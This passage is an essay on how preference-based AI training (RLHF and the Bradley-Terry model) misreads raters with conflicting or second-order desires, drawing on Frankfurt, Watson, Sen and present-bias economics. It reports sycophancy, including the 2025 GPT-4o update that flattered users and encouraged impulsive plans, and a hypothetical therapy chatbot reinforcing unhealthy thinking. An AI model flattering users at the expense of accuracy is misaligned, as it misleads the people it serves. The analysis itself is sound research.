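# Second-order desires and inner conflict as problems for preference-based AI training

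## How do people's ratings train an AI system, and what do they assume about the rater?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write down a rule for a good answer. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. RLHF turns large numbers of these judgements into a training signal. A rating is any such judgement, whether the person picks one of two answers, gives a score or clicks a thumbs-up, and a rater is the person who gives it.

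The method treats a rating as evidence of what the rater prefers. But people often have conflicting preferences, and sometimes they want things they wish they did not want. When that happens, it is unclear which preference a rating reflects.

Suppose a writer shows a chatbot her draft, and the website gives her two answers side by side and asks which is better. Answer A praises the draft, and answer B names its main flaw. She enjoys A but wishes she were someone who wanted B. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms, her desire for praise is a first-order desire, because it is for something other than a desire, and her wish to want the criticism is a second-order desire, because it is about her own desires.

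She wants praise to have less of a pull on her, which is a second-order desire because it is about another of her desires. Her conflict would be simpler if she just wanted both praise and a better book. Those are first-order desires, and she could trade one off against the other as a traveller trades price against comfort. She is a divided rater, meaning a rater who has conflicting preferences about the same outputs. Suppose she clicks on A.

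### From a click to a trained system

Before collecting ratings, developers train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. RLHF proper starts with the ratings, most of which are comparisons between two answers. A common format is a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. According to Lambert, the developers still reduced each rating to a choice between A and B before training on it. A rater who hesitated for a minute and then marked A as very slightly better would therefore produce the same training data as one who loved A and hated B. The choice also shows only which answer the rater preferred, and both may be poor.

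Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly a rater would rate that answer. Finally, they use these predictions to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The writer has no part in this last stage. The reward model predicts ratings for a huge number of answers that neither she nor any other rater has read.

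Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. They keep the same assumptions about how preferences produce ratings, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues note in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), so what follows applies to these methods too.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and r(B) for the reward of answer B. The chance that the rater prefers A is then

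P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. Dandekar and colleagues' version of the formula also multiplies the rewards by a constant. When the constant is large, the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher reward, and when it is near zero, the rater chooses almost at random.

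The rewards aren't known in advance, so training uses the formula in reverse, and the algorithm finds rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison that A won, the penalty is the negative logarithm of P(A over B). If the reward model initially gives the two answers equal scores, the penalty for the writer's choice of A is 0.69. If A scored 2 points higher than B, the penalty would be 0.13. The algorithm therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and because the reward model generalises, this tends to raise the scores of other answers that resemble A.

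All this involves some strong assumptions about a single rater:

- Each answer has one worth to her, which fits in one number.
- The number stays put. It is the same before and after she has rated a hundred other answers.
- When she picks the answer with the lower number, that is a random slip, and how often she slips depends only on the gap.
- Her preferences line up. If she tends to prefer A to B and B to C, she tends to prefer A to C.

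Now suppose the writer rates the same pair on several evenings and picks A three times out of four. The formula turns this into a gap of about 1.1, a mild preference for A. Sometimes that is a fair reading. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which is otherwise critical of RLHF, accepts that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But this writer has a strong liking for praise and a strong wish to be rid of that liking, and the formula can't record the two separately.

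The justification for representing preferences with a single number comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. Two of those axioms are that she can rank any two options and that her rankings never run in a circle. The slides for *Lecture 8*, which accompany Lambert's textbook, present this theorem as the result RLHF relies on, then list why its conditions mostly fail there: preferences drift while people rate, depend on framing, can run in circles when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. An earlier paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), traced RLHF back to inherited assumptions, including that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured".

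This literature touches on the writer's difficulty only in passing. Lambert, citing Albert Hirschman, mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences. He adds that the RLHF process does not reflect this view. Dandekar and colleagues come even closer to her case when they state RLHF's standard assumption, that people choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. Under that assumption, her click on A means that praise serves her long-term aims, which she would deny.

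Ghafouri and colleagues still think the formula is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold stable views and can express them through the interface. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions. For example, few raters would feel conflicted about whether a recipe should leave out the flour. The problems arise in personal and value-laden cases, where a rater has something at stake besides the quality of the text.

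### What inner conflict is not

A set of ratings can favor A in some comparisons and B in others for several reasons, most of which involve no inner conflict.

People may simply disagree. If the writer's editor compares the same two answers and wholeheartedly prefers B, the data contain one vote for each answer, but the editor has no inner conflict. One proposed remedy for disagreement is to fit a separate reward model to each person. This would work well for the editor but do little for the writer, because her model would learn whichever of her conflicting preferences determined her clicks. Some apparent disagreement is about the meaning of words. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

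The writer might also choose A out of ignorance, because she thinks the praise is accurate. If so, showing her the flaw would change her choice and leave no conflict. Dandekar and colleagues show how beliefs affect ratings with the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and one who doubts its skill prefers the detour, although both want a quick and safe trip. In an experiment, the researchers shifted people's ratings by changing what the raters believed about the system's abilities. The writer's conflict is different because she still enjoys A when she knows about the flaw.

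Some ratings are careless, such as a slip of the mouse or a snap judgement at the end of a long shift. Others are non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that raters have to judge even generic greetings, which give them almost nothing to prefer. Ratings like these reflect little or no preference, unlike the writer's, which reflects one of two strong preferences.

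Finally, people change their minds. Suppose that after a year of writing workshops she finds praise dull and picks B without hesitation. Her two ratings contradict each other, but she need not have been conflicted on either day, because inner conflict requires having both preferences at the same time. Preferences can also drift over much shorter periods. Lambert mentions shifts while rating many examples in a row, which the usual mathematics treats as independent.

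The reward model receives the rater's clicks but no information about what caused them. Researchers can measure how often one person's ratings contradict each other, but they cannot determine from that count alone which of these causes was responsible.

### Annotators and users

Ratings come from paid annotators and from users. Annotators usually work through a company that sells data to AI developers. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities; a small contract costs around $500,000. Users rate answers in their own conversations, mostly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and without instructions.

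Inner conflict is likely to matter more in users' ratings than in annotators'. An annotator who received the writer's draft along with answers A and B would pick B if his instructions put accuracy above friendliness. He may love praise for his own work as much as she does, but this draft isn't his, and he doesn't have to decide which consideration matters more. The writer is rating answers about her own draft, without instructions, while she is still enjoying A.

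The rater is sometimes also a user of the model. In the interface from Anthropic's early work, annotators held a conversation with the model themselves and chose between its replies, which gave them at least a small stake in the outcome. Lambert reports a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people might reduce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. But it would make longer conversations impractical to rate, since somebody has to keep the conversation going in real time.

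In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", where one would expect to find raters with conflicting desires. The episode is limited evidence about inner conflict, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its assessment early, and the users who clicked thumbs-up may have been pleased without reservation.

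### How far developers still rely on ratings

Human ratings are now one of several training signals. In 2025 OpenAI said its reward signals had to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. A program can check some of this without a rater, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. But it can't check whether the writer should get A or B, so cases like hers depend on written principles and the judgement of a human or an AI.

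The leading developers' most recent documents only partly explain how they use human ratings. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material and refers to reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short training section that covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and adherence to written policies but does not mention human ratings. This omission is weak evidence that none were used, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows for training on people's interactions with ChatGPT without specifying whether that includes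 their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Lambert describes the balance between human ratings and ratings by other AI models as unknown for the latest systems.

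## When a person's desires conflict, which of them is the person's own?

The writer clicked on the praise because she wanted praise, so in one sense her rating expressed what she wanted. The next morning she might still say that it wasn't what she *really* wanted, and most people would understand her. It is harder to explain what she would mean, because she had both desires and the desire for praise was stronger when she clicked. Most modern discussion of the problem starts from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

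### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices because they can also want to have different desires from the ones they have. He points out that we learn little from hearing that someone wants something. A woman may want praise even if she doesn't notice the desire, sincerely denies it, or wants something else much more. Frankfurt therefore reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. If she fully intends to work all afternoon but reads the news instead, her will is the desire to read the news.

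Clicking a button is an action, so the writer's will when she rates is whichever desire moves her to click. It may not be a desire for the answer she picks. She might crave praise and still click on B because she wants the chatbot to criticise her more in future. Her will would then be the desire for criticism.

A second-order desire can be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew the craving firsthand. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly lock the drug away in case he comes to crave it. A second-order volition is a stronger kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt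 argues that this man must already want to concentrate, because otherwise he would have no such desire to be moved by.

The writer may wish she were the kind of person who wanted criticism but not want it now, which would put her in the doctor's position. Or she may already want criticism somewhat and want that desire to determine what she does, in which case she has a second-order volition. From here on, we assume she has one.

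Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical dependence and will certainly take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. When it loses, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him, because he wanted the craving to lose. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The craving would move him whether he approved or not, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's word for someone with no second-order volitions. He may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but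 he doesn't care which desire wins.

Three raters who resemble these addicts could all click on A:

- The unwilling rater clicks on A because her desire for praise is stronger, and she wishes it weren't. Her click expresses a desire that she disowns. This is the writer.
- The willing rater enjoys flattery and is glad that she does. If praise began to bore her, she would try to get the enjoyment back. Her click expresses a desire that she stands behind.
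- The wanton rater may like useful criticism too, but it has never occurred to her to care which liking moves her. Her click expresses her stronger desire, and she has no further attitude for it to express or betray.

Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons and thinks adults sometimes act wantonly. Much everyday rating is probably wanton too, since few people ask how they feel about their reasons for clicking a thumbs-up.

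The comparison with addiction is imperfect because the addicts can't help themselves, whereas nothing prevented the writer from clicking on B. But Frankfurt's definition doesn't require an irresistible craving, or even a struggle, so she may still have wanted her desire for criticism to determine her choice. He observes that some people act nastily when they want to be kind, without forethought or resistance. The writer could easily have made a quick click in the same way.

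### What gives a second-order desire its authority?

The writer's wish about her desires is itself a desire, so why should it settle what she really wants when her desire for praise doesn't? The philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection in *Free Agency* (1975). He argued that second-order volitions only add contenders to the conflict, and that a person could be a wanton about those too. The writer might want her desire for criticism to win, but after a miserable week she might also want to go easy on herself and let her desire for comfort win. If a third-order desire decides between these, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

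Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires might become a helpless bystander to her own behaviour. But he thought she could end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, he wrote, and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that the orders weren't what mattered. If being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the refusal is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, it's unclear why she has to commit to a desire rather than to a course of action.

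In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that a person can stop reflecting on her desires without stopping arbitrarily. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the result stops arbitrarily if she stops because she is bored, but not if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person who makes a decisive commitment expects any further reflection to confirm it.

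This explains why she doesn't have to keep reflecting forever, but I would not call the authority problem solved until it is clear what she is checking when she reflects.

Checks on a sum can converge because the sum has a correct answer. If the writer is confident because she thinks criticism is worth wanting, her judgement of its worth seems to be what makes the desire her own, which is close to Watson's view. She could also be confident and wrong, as people sometimes are about sums.

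In the same essay, Frankfurt distinguishes desires that a person ranks against each other from desires that she rejects altogether. Someone who prefers a film to a concert will go to the concert if the film is sold out. But someone who wants to compliment an acquaintance, and also feels a spiteful urge to hurt him, won't hurt him as the next best thing if she never gets the chance to compliment him. The same distinction applies to the writer if answer B fails to load. If she happily settles for A, she has ranked praise below criticism, but if she would rather have no answer, she has rejected the desire for praise.

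In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced people's decisive motives to reason and love. The writer's love of her book might then explain why her desire for criticism counts as her own in a way that her desire for praise does not. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but denies that they are enough to explain what makes someone a person. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects to the ideal of wholeheartedness, which treats a harmonious self as the healthy one. A writer who needs both encouragement and criticism may have good reason to remain ambivalent.

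### Watson's values and Bratman's policies

Watson's alternative goes back to Plato, who held that reason is itself a source of motivation, because to judge something good is already to want it. David Hume, by contrast, thought that reason works out how to satisfy desires but doesn't supply any. Watson concludes that some of a person's wants come from her judgements of what is worthwhile, while others arise whether or not she thinks their objects are worthwhile.

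Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts a man who chooses celibacy although he thinks sex is good with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man thinks he loses something by being celibate. Similarly, if the writer thinks she would lose something by never hearing the praise, she values praise too, only less than criticism.

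On this view, a person's values form her standpoint, and she acts freely to the extent that they determine what she does. The regress never starts, because she can reject some of her values only on the basis of others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. She also doesn't usually need second-order desires to make up her mind, since Watson thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom which of their desires they would like to act on. A rating form is closer to Watson's picture in this respect, because the writer uses it to judge which answer is better, not to report on her desires.

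Her reply still might not express her values. Watson stresses that the object of a desire doesn't identify its source. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant. Similarly, the writer may pick A because flattery is pleasant or because she judges that she will never finish the book without encouragement. Watson also notes that a strong desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. He therefore ties a person's values to what she would say in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", and the writer is unlikely to be in one just after reading a compliment.

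Watson later conceded that he had tied valuing too closely to judging best. A person can do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, without thinking it the best thing to do or feeling conflicted. On a bad evening, the writer might likewise click on A while thinking B the better answer, and have no regrets.

The philosopher Michael Bratman locates a person's standpoint in her plans. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Structures of Agency*, he agrees with Watson that a hierarchy of desires alone gives no level special authority. He appeals instead to self-governing policies, which are general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating. The writer, for example, might have a policy of giving no weight to flattery when she judges comments on her work.

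Bratman argues that a policy has more authority than a desire, drawing on John Locke's idea that psychological connections over time make someone the same person. When the writer plans today to revise a chapter tomorrow, her plan refers to something she herself will do, and her intention tomorrow carries it out. Plans connect her earlier and later life in a way that a passing craving doesn't. A policy can also settle matters that her judgements of value leave open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who might have found no answer to which was better. On Bratman's account, he can come to value one over the other by adopting a policy of giving it more weight.

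The reviewer doubts that the policies work as Bratman claims. Bratman says that a policy of giving no weight to one's desire for revenge would rule out both "I desire revenge, so I'll do this" and "revenge is justified, so I'll do this". But the second thought doesn't mention the desire, and the reviewer doesn't see how the policy could rule it out. This is a serious problem for the writer, because she is unlikely to think "I like praise, so I'll click on A". She is more likely to find A perceptive and B a little unfair, and never realise that her policy applies.

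Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, returns to Sartre's young man and supposes that he decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision fits a value that he holds and doesn't think is outweighed, so he governs himself both times, but he governs himself less well over time because he didn't stick to his earlier plan. A rater who picks A on Monday for encouragement and B on Tuesday for accuracy could be in the same position, and her ratings would both be her own even though they contradict each other.

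### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts both make it natural to side with a person's considered view over an impulse. The best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck has the chance to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) recounts that Huck has learned that Jim is someone else's property and that people go to hell for helping as he has. But he keeps thinking of Jim's kindness and company on the river, and in the end he decides he will go to hell and keeps Jim's secret.

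Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call cases like this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, usually for the worse. Huck acts against his judgement but does the right thing, and readers admire him for it. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this admiration can't be explained by theories that trace praiseworthy action to a "Real Self" made up of reflective reason or higher-order volitions. On their own Whole Self theory, a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the better its motives are integrated into their overall personality. Motives are well integrated when they are deeply held and don't conflict with other deeply held beliefs and desires. Huck can deserve credit for his sympathy even if he has never endorsed it.

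Frankfurt's theory concerns which desires are a person's own, so the badness of Huck's principles does not show that the theory is wrong. Frankfurt says explicitly that second-order volitions need not be moral. People can form them capriciously and irresponsibly. A committed racist who wants his racist desires to move him owns those desires in Frankfurt's sense, but this does not make them any better.

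The case is more troubling for Frankfurt if we can earn praise only through desires that are our own. If Huck's sympathy were as foreign to him as the craving is to the unwilling addict, it would be odd to admire *him* for acting on it. A defender of Frankfurt could reject that condition on praise, or argue that Huck has sided with his sympathy. A second-order volition is a preference about which desire should move one to act, which is different from a belief about what is right. When Huck accepts damnation, he may be committing himself to his friendship with Jim while still believing it is wrong to help him.

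Watson also has a reply, since he allows that people can be as alienated from their upbringing as from their appetites. A man raised to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving his wife even though he no longer sees any reason to stay. Perhaps Huck's conscience is likewise left over from his upbringing. But this reply works only if Huck doesn't really believe what he learned in Sunday school, and in the counterexample he does. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and others have drawn from it. Even if he is right about the novel, a philosopher can still describe a boy who fits the argument.

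A rater could also be like Huck. A second writer, for example, might sincerely believe, as her teachers taught her, that enjoying praise is vanity and that serious writers want harsh treatment. But harsh comments stop her from writing for months, and her liking for encouragement is old, steady and connected to everything she enjoys about the work. When she clicks on A, she goes against her considered view, yet on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory the click may be truer to her than a click on B. Whether AI training should defer to considered views is a separate question, taken up later. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* argues that an account of autonomy should focus more on which desires a person has reason to have and act on, and less on which are her own.

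### Putting preferences about preferences into numbers

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't represent preferences about preferences, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated them formally in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). In his decision theory, people rank propositions, meaning ways the world might be. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to not smoking". A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer that he preferred abstaining without contradicting himself, because he is ranking different propositions.

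Here is how this might look for the writer, with invented numbers for how good each combination would be in her eyes:

| | She receives A (praise) | She receives B (criticism) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants praise | 6 | 4 |
| She wants criticism | 2 | 10 |

She would most like to receive criticism and welcome it. Unwelcome criticism is useful but hurts, and praise is of little use to her when she wants criticism. Suppose that a coin toss decides which answer she gets, and that she thinks there is a 90% chance she will want praise when it arrives. Jeffrey's theory values a proposition by averaging over the ways it could come true:

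- Receiving A: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6
- Receiving B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6
- Wanting praise: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5
- Wanting criticism: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

Suppose a person prefers A to B, and also prefers wanting criticism to wanting praise. One consistent scale can assign scores to all four, but comparing A with B provides information only about the scores of A and B.

The example relies on the coin. If she always received whatever she wanted, she would get A only when she wanted praise, an outcome worth 6, and B only when she wanted criticism, an outcome worth 10. She would then prefer B, and the table would no longer show a conflict. So Jeffrey's method can represent her conflict only if what she gets can differ from what she wants. The method also gives her second-order preference no special authority. That preference gives her a reason to change her tastes, perhaps by joining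 a writing workshop, but with her current tastes, A still scores higher tonight.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticized his discipline for giving a person one preference ordering and expecting it to describe her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed that people can have several rankings of the same options, as well as a meta-ranking, which ranks those rankings. He meant this to account for thoughts such as a smoker's wish to enjoy smoking less.

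To apply this to the writer, add an answer C, which praises the draft's opening and then mentions the flaw. She could rank the three answers in several ways:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pleasure | A | C | B |
| By use to the book | B | C | A |
| By tact | C | B | A |

Her choices follow the pleasure ranking. Her meta-ranking orders these preferences by how much she would like to have them, with usefulness to the book first, tact second and pleasure last. The willing rater also chooses by pleasure, but her meta-ranking puts pleasure first. If a developer asked both to compare A with B, A with C and B with C, they would give the same answers.

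Collecting more comparisons of this sort wouldn't separate them. Three answers can be ranked in six ways without ties, and those six rankings can themselves be ranked in 720 ways. A complete, consistent set of choices determines one of the six rankings but is compatible with all 720 meta-rankings. Sen's framework helps describe what is missing from the data, but it doesn't identify any ranking as the person's own, which still requires a theory like Frankfurt's or Watson's.

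### What does the click on A express?

On each of these theories, the click expresses a desire that moved the writer. They differ on what would make that desire her own:

| Theory | The desire behind the click is her own if... |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | she wants that desire to be the one that moves her |
| Frankfurt, 1987 | she backs it without reservation and expects further reflection to confirm this |
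| Watson, 1975 | it comes from her judgement that A is the better answer, and she would stand by that judgement in a cool moment |
| Bratman | she has a policy of giving weight to what attracts her in A |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | it runs deep in her and conflicts little with her other deep beliefs and desires |

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about praise and blame, so the last row extends it to ownership. The writer as first described fails Frankfurt's tests and probably Watson's and Bratman's too. The second writer, who had stern teachers, fails Frankfurt's and Watson's tests but may pass Arpaly and Schroeder's.

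A comparison doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met. Each concerns something besides the strength of the desire that won, such as the writer's attitude to that desire, where it came from or how it fits with the rest of her. The willing and the unwilling rater could desire A equally strongly and choose it equally often, and the Bradley-Terry formula would then give the same rewards for both. A click on B wouldn't show whether the winning desire was the writer's own either. She may have picked B because she wants the criticism, or because her teachers made her ashamed to pick anything else.

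Developers could ask her whether she is happy to have chosen as she did. Her answer would provide evidence that the comparison doesn't, but it could be wrong. Frankfurt allows that people can be mistaken about what they want, and Watson allows that a desire can influence their judgement while it lasts. If developers asked right after the click, while she was still enjoying the compliment, she might sincerely reply that she had simply picked the better answer.

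## What do choices reveal when a person struggles with self-control?

Frankfurt and Watson disagreed about what makes a desire a person's own, but both looked for the answer in the mind of the person choosing. Economists have mostly focused on the choice itself. According to the theory of revealed preference, someone who takes A when she could have had B prefers A. With enough choices, an observer can work out her whole ranking without asking how she feels. The Bradley-Terry formula applies the same idea but allows for random errors.

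Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain what can go wrong with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest eats nearly all of them, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. Perhaps the guest loves chips and wants more. But the guest may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else, in which case an attentive host makes things worse. With a bowl of salad, refilling would be fine. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that online platforms make the host's mistake when they infer what users want from what users do, and that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would make it. (Their model of such users, who have an impulsive and a forward-looking system, comes up later in connection with training.)

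Failures of self-control mostly go in one direction, towards whatever is pleasant now, so the guest's lapses would not cancel out over many parties as random ones would tend to. Watching more parties would only make the host more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Such a person may be very impatient, but she doesn't change her mind just because a date gets closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), doubt that most people are this consistent. They suggest that on 1 February virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but that when 1 April comes, most people are apt to put the work off until 15 April.

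Present bias means giving immediate rewards and costs extra weight. The economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), represented it with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised to describe altruism between generations:

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

u(t) is how good things are for the person at time t, and U(t) is how she values her whole future from that point. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which compounds with each period of delay. The present-bias factor β is between 0 and 1 and applies only once, to everything that isn't happening now. In one of Laibson's illustrations, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99. A pleasure worth 100 today is then worth 59.4 if it comes one period later and 58.8 if it comes two periods later, so almost all of the loss comes from β.

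To see how this reverses a preference, let β be 0.5 and ignore ordinary discounting. Suppose answer A gives the writer 5 units of pleasure as she reads it, and answer B gives her 8 units of benefit the next day, when she revises her draft.

| When she compares them | Value of A | Value of B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before reading | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | B |
| While reading | 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | A |

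The answers are the same on both days. The day before, the pleasure and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves both and doesn't change their order. Once she is reading, β halves only the benefit.

With these numbers, she changes her mind if β is below 0.625. A much milder bias is enough if criticism also hurts. Suppose the hurt of reading B immediately subtracts 2 units and β is 0.85. When she is reading, B is worth 0.85 × 8 − 2 = 4.8 to her, which is still less than 5. The day before, she would have valued B at 5.1 and the alternative at 4.25.

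### When the rating is requested

Laibson and other economists treat a person with such preferences as a series of selves, each in control for one period. A rating given in the moment records the preference of the self who is reading. If the website had asked the writer a day earlier which kind of answer she wanted, it would have recorded the equally sincere preference of a self who didn't have to face the criticism yet.

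Present bias may not explain her click, because she has already read both answers by the time she clicks. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn that present bias concerns when people experience pleasures and burdens, which may not be when money changes hands. Likewise, a rating should be analyzed by when she expects to feel its effects. If she treats her click as a request for the kind of feedback she will get next week, the pleasure and the benefit are both in the future, and the model predicts that she will choose B. Present bias explains her click on A only if the click gives her something now, perhaps because the conversation continues from the answer she picks. She may also be using the button to report how she feels rather than to choose between future outcomes.

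Asking her the next day could overcorrect. The pleasure of A would be over and the benefit of B would be arriving, so if she considered only the present and the future, she would prefer B by 8 to 0. She would prefer B even if its benefit were only 1, although in that case she would have preferred A by 2.5 to 0.5 on the day before reading. Real people presumably give some weight to remembered pleasure, but the formula leaves out the past.

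Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem for an AI assistant in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her some fast food. Present bias could explain her change of mind, which would be a reason to side with the earlier Alice. But the earlier self isn't always wiser. In another of their examples, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. If developers then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences, it may encourage the same patterns even if he would have come to question them. The timing of a rating therefore partly determines which self's preference it records. A later section discusses whether the long-run self should define a person's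 welfare.

### Conflict at a single moment

In Laibson's model, the writer is in conflict with her past and future selves, but she has a single set of preferences at any one time, so she isn't strictly a divided rater. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) places the conflict within a single moment. It models a person as an organisation containing a farsighted planner and a myopic doer, and compares them to the owners and managers of a firm. The doer considers only current utility, while the planner considers the whole lifetime, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) explains in its background to Thaler's Nobel prize.

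With the same numbers as before, the writer's planner prefers B by 8 to 5. Her doer prefers A by 5 to 0, and would still prefer A even if the benefit of B were 800. If the doer controls the click, the rating records only which answer is more pleasant to read. But the planner can restrict the doer or change its incentives, as owners can with managers, for example by putting savings into a pension that the doer can't touch. A writer who had made a firm rule never to reward flattery might click on B, and the rating would then record the planner's preference. The click alone wouldn't show whether the planner or the doer had controlled it.

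In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, a review of the field, Shefrin (2025) argues that three decades of evidence fit the two-system approach better than the series of selves. He helped invent the two-system approach, so he is hardly neutral. His main complaint is that each self in the series deliberates quickly and without effort. Such models therefore leave out fast, automatic choices, which include many thumbs-up ratings.

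Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the same struggles without dividing the person. They imagine a woman who will have either a vegetarian dish or a hamburger for lunch. In the morning she prefers the vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. She would therefore rather go to a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than to one that serves both. Even if she resisted the hamburger, resisting would spoil her lunch a little. Their formula for the value of a menu M is

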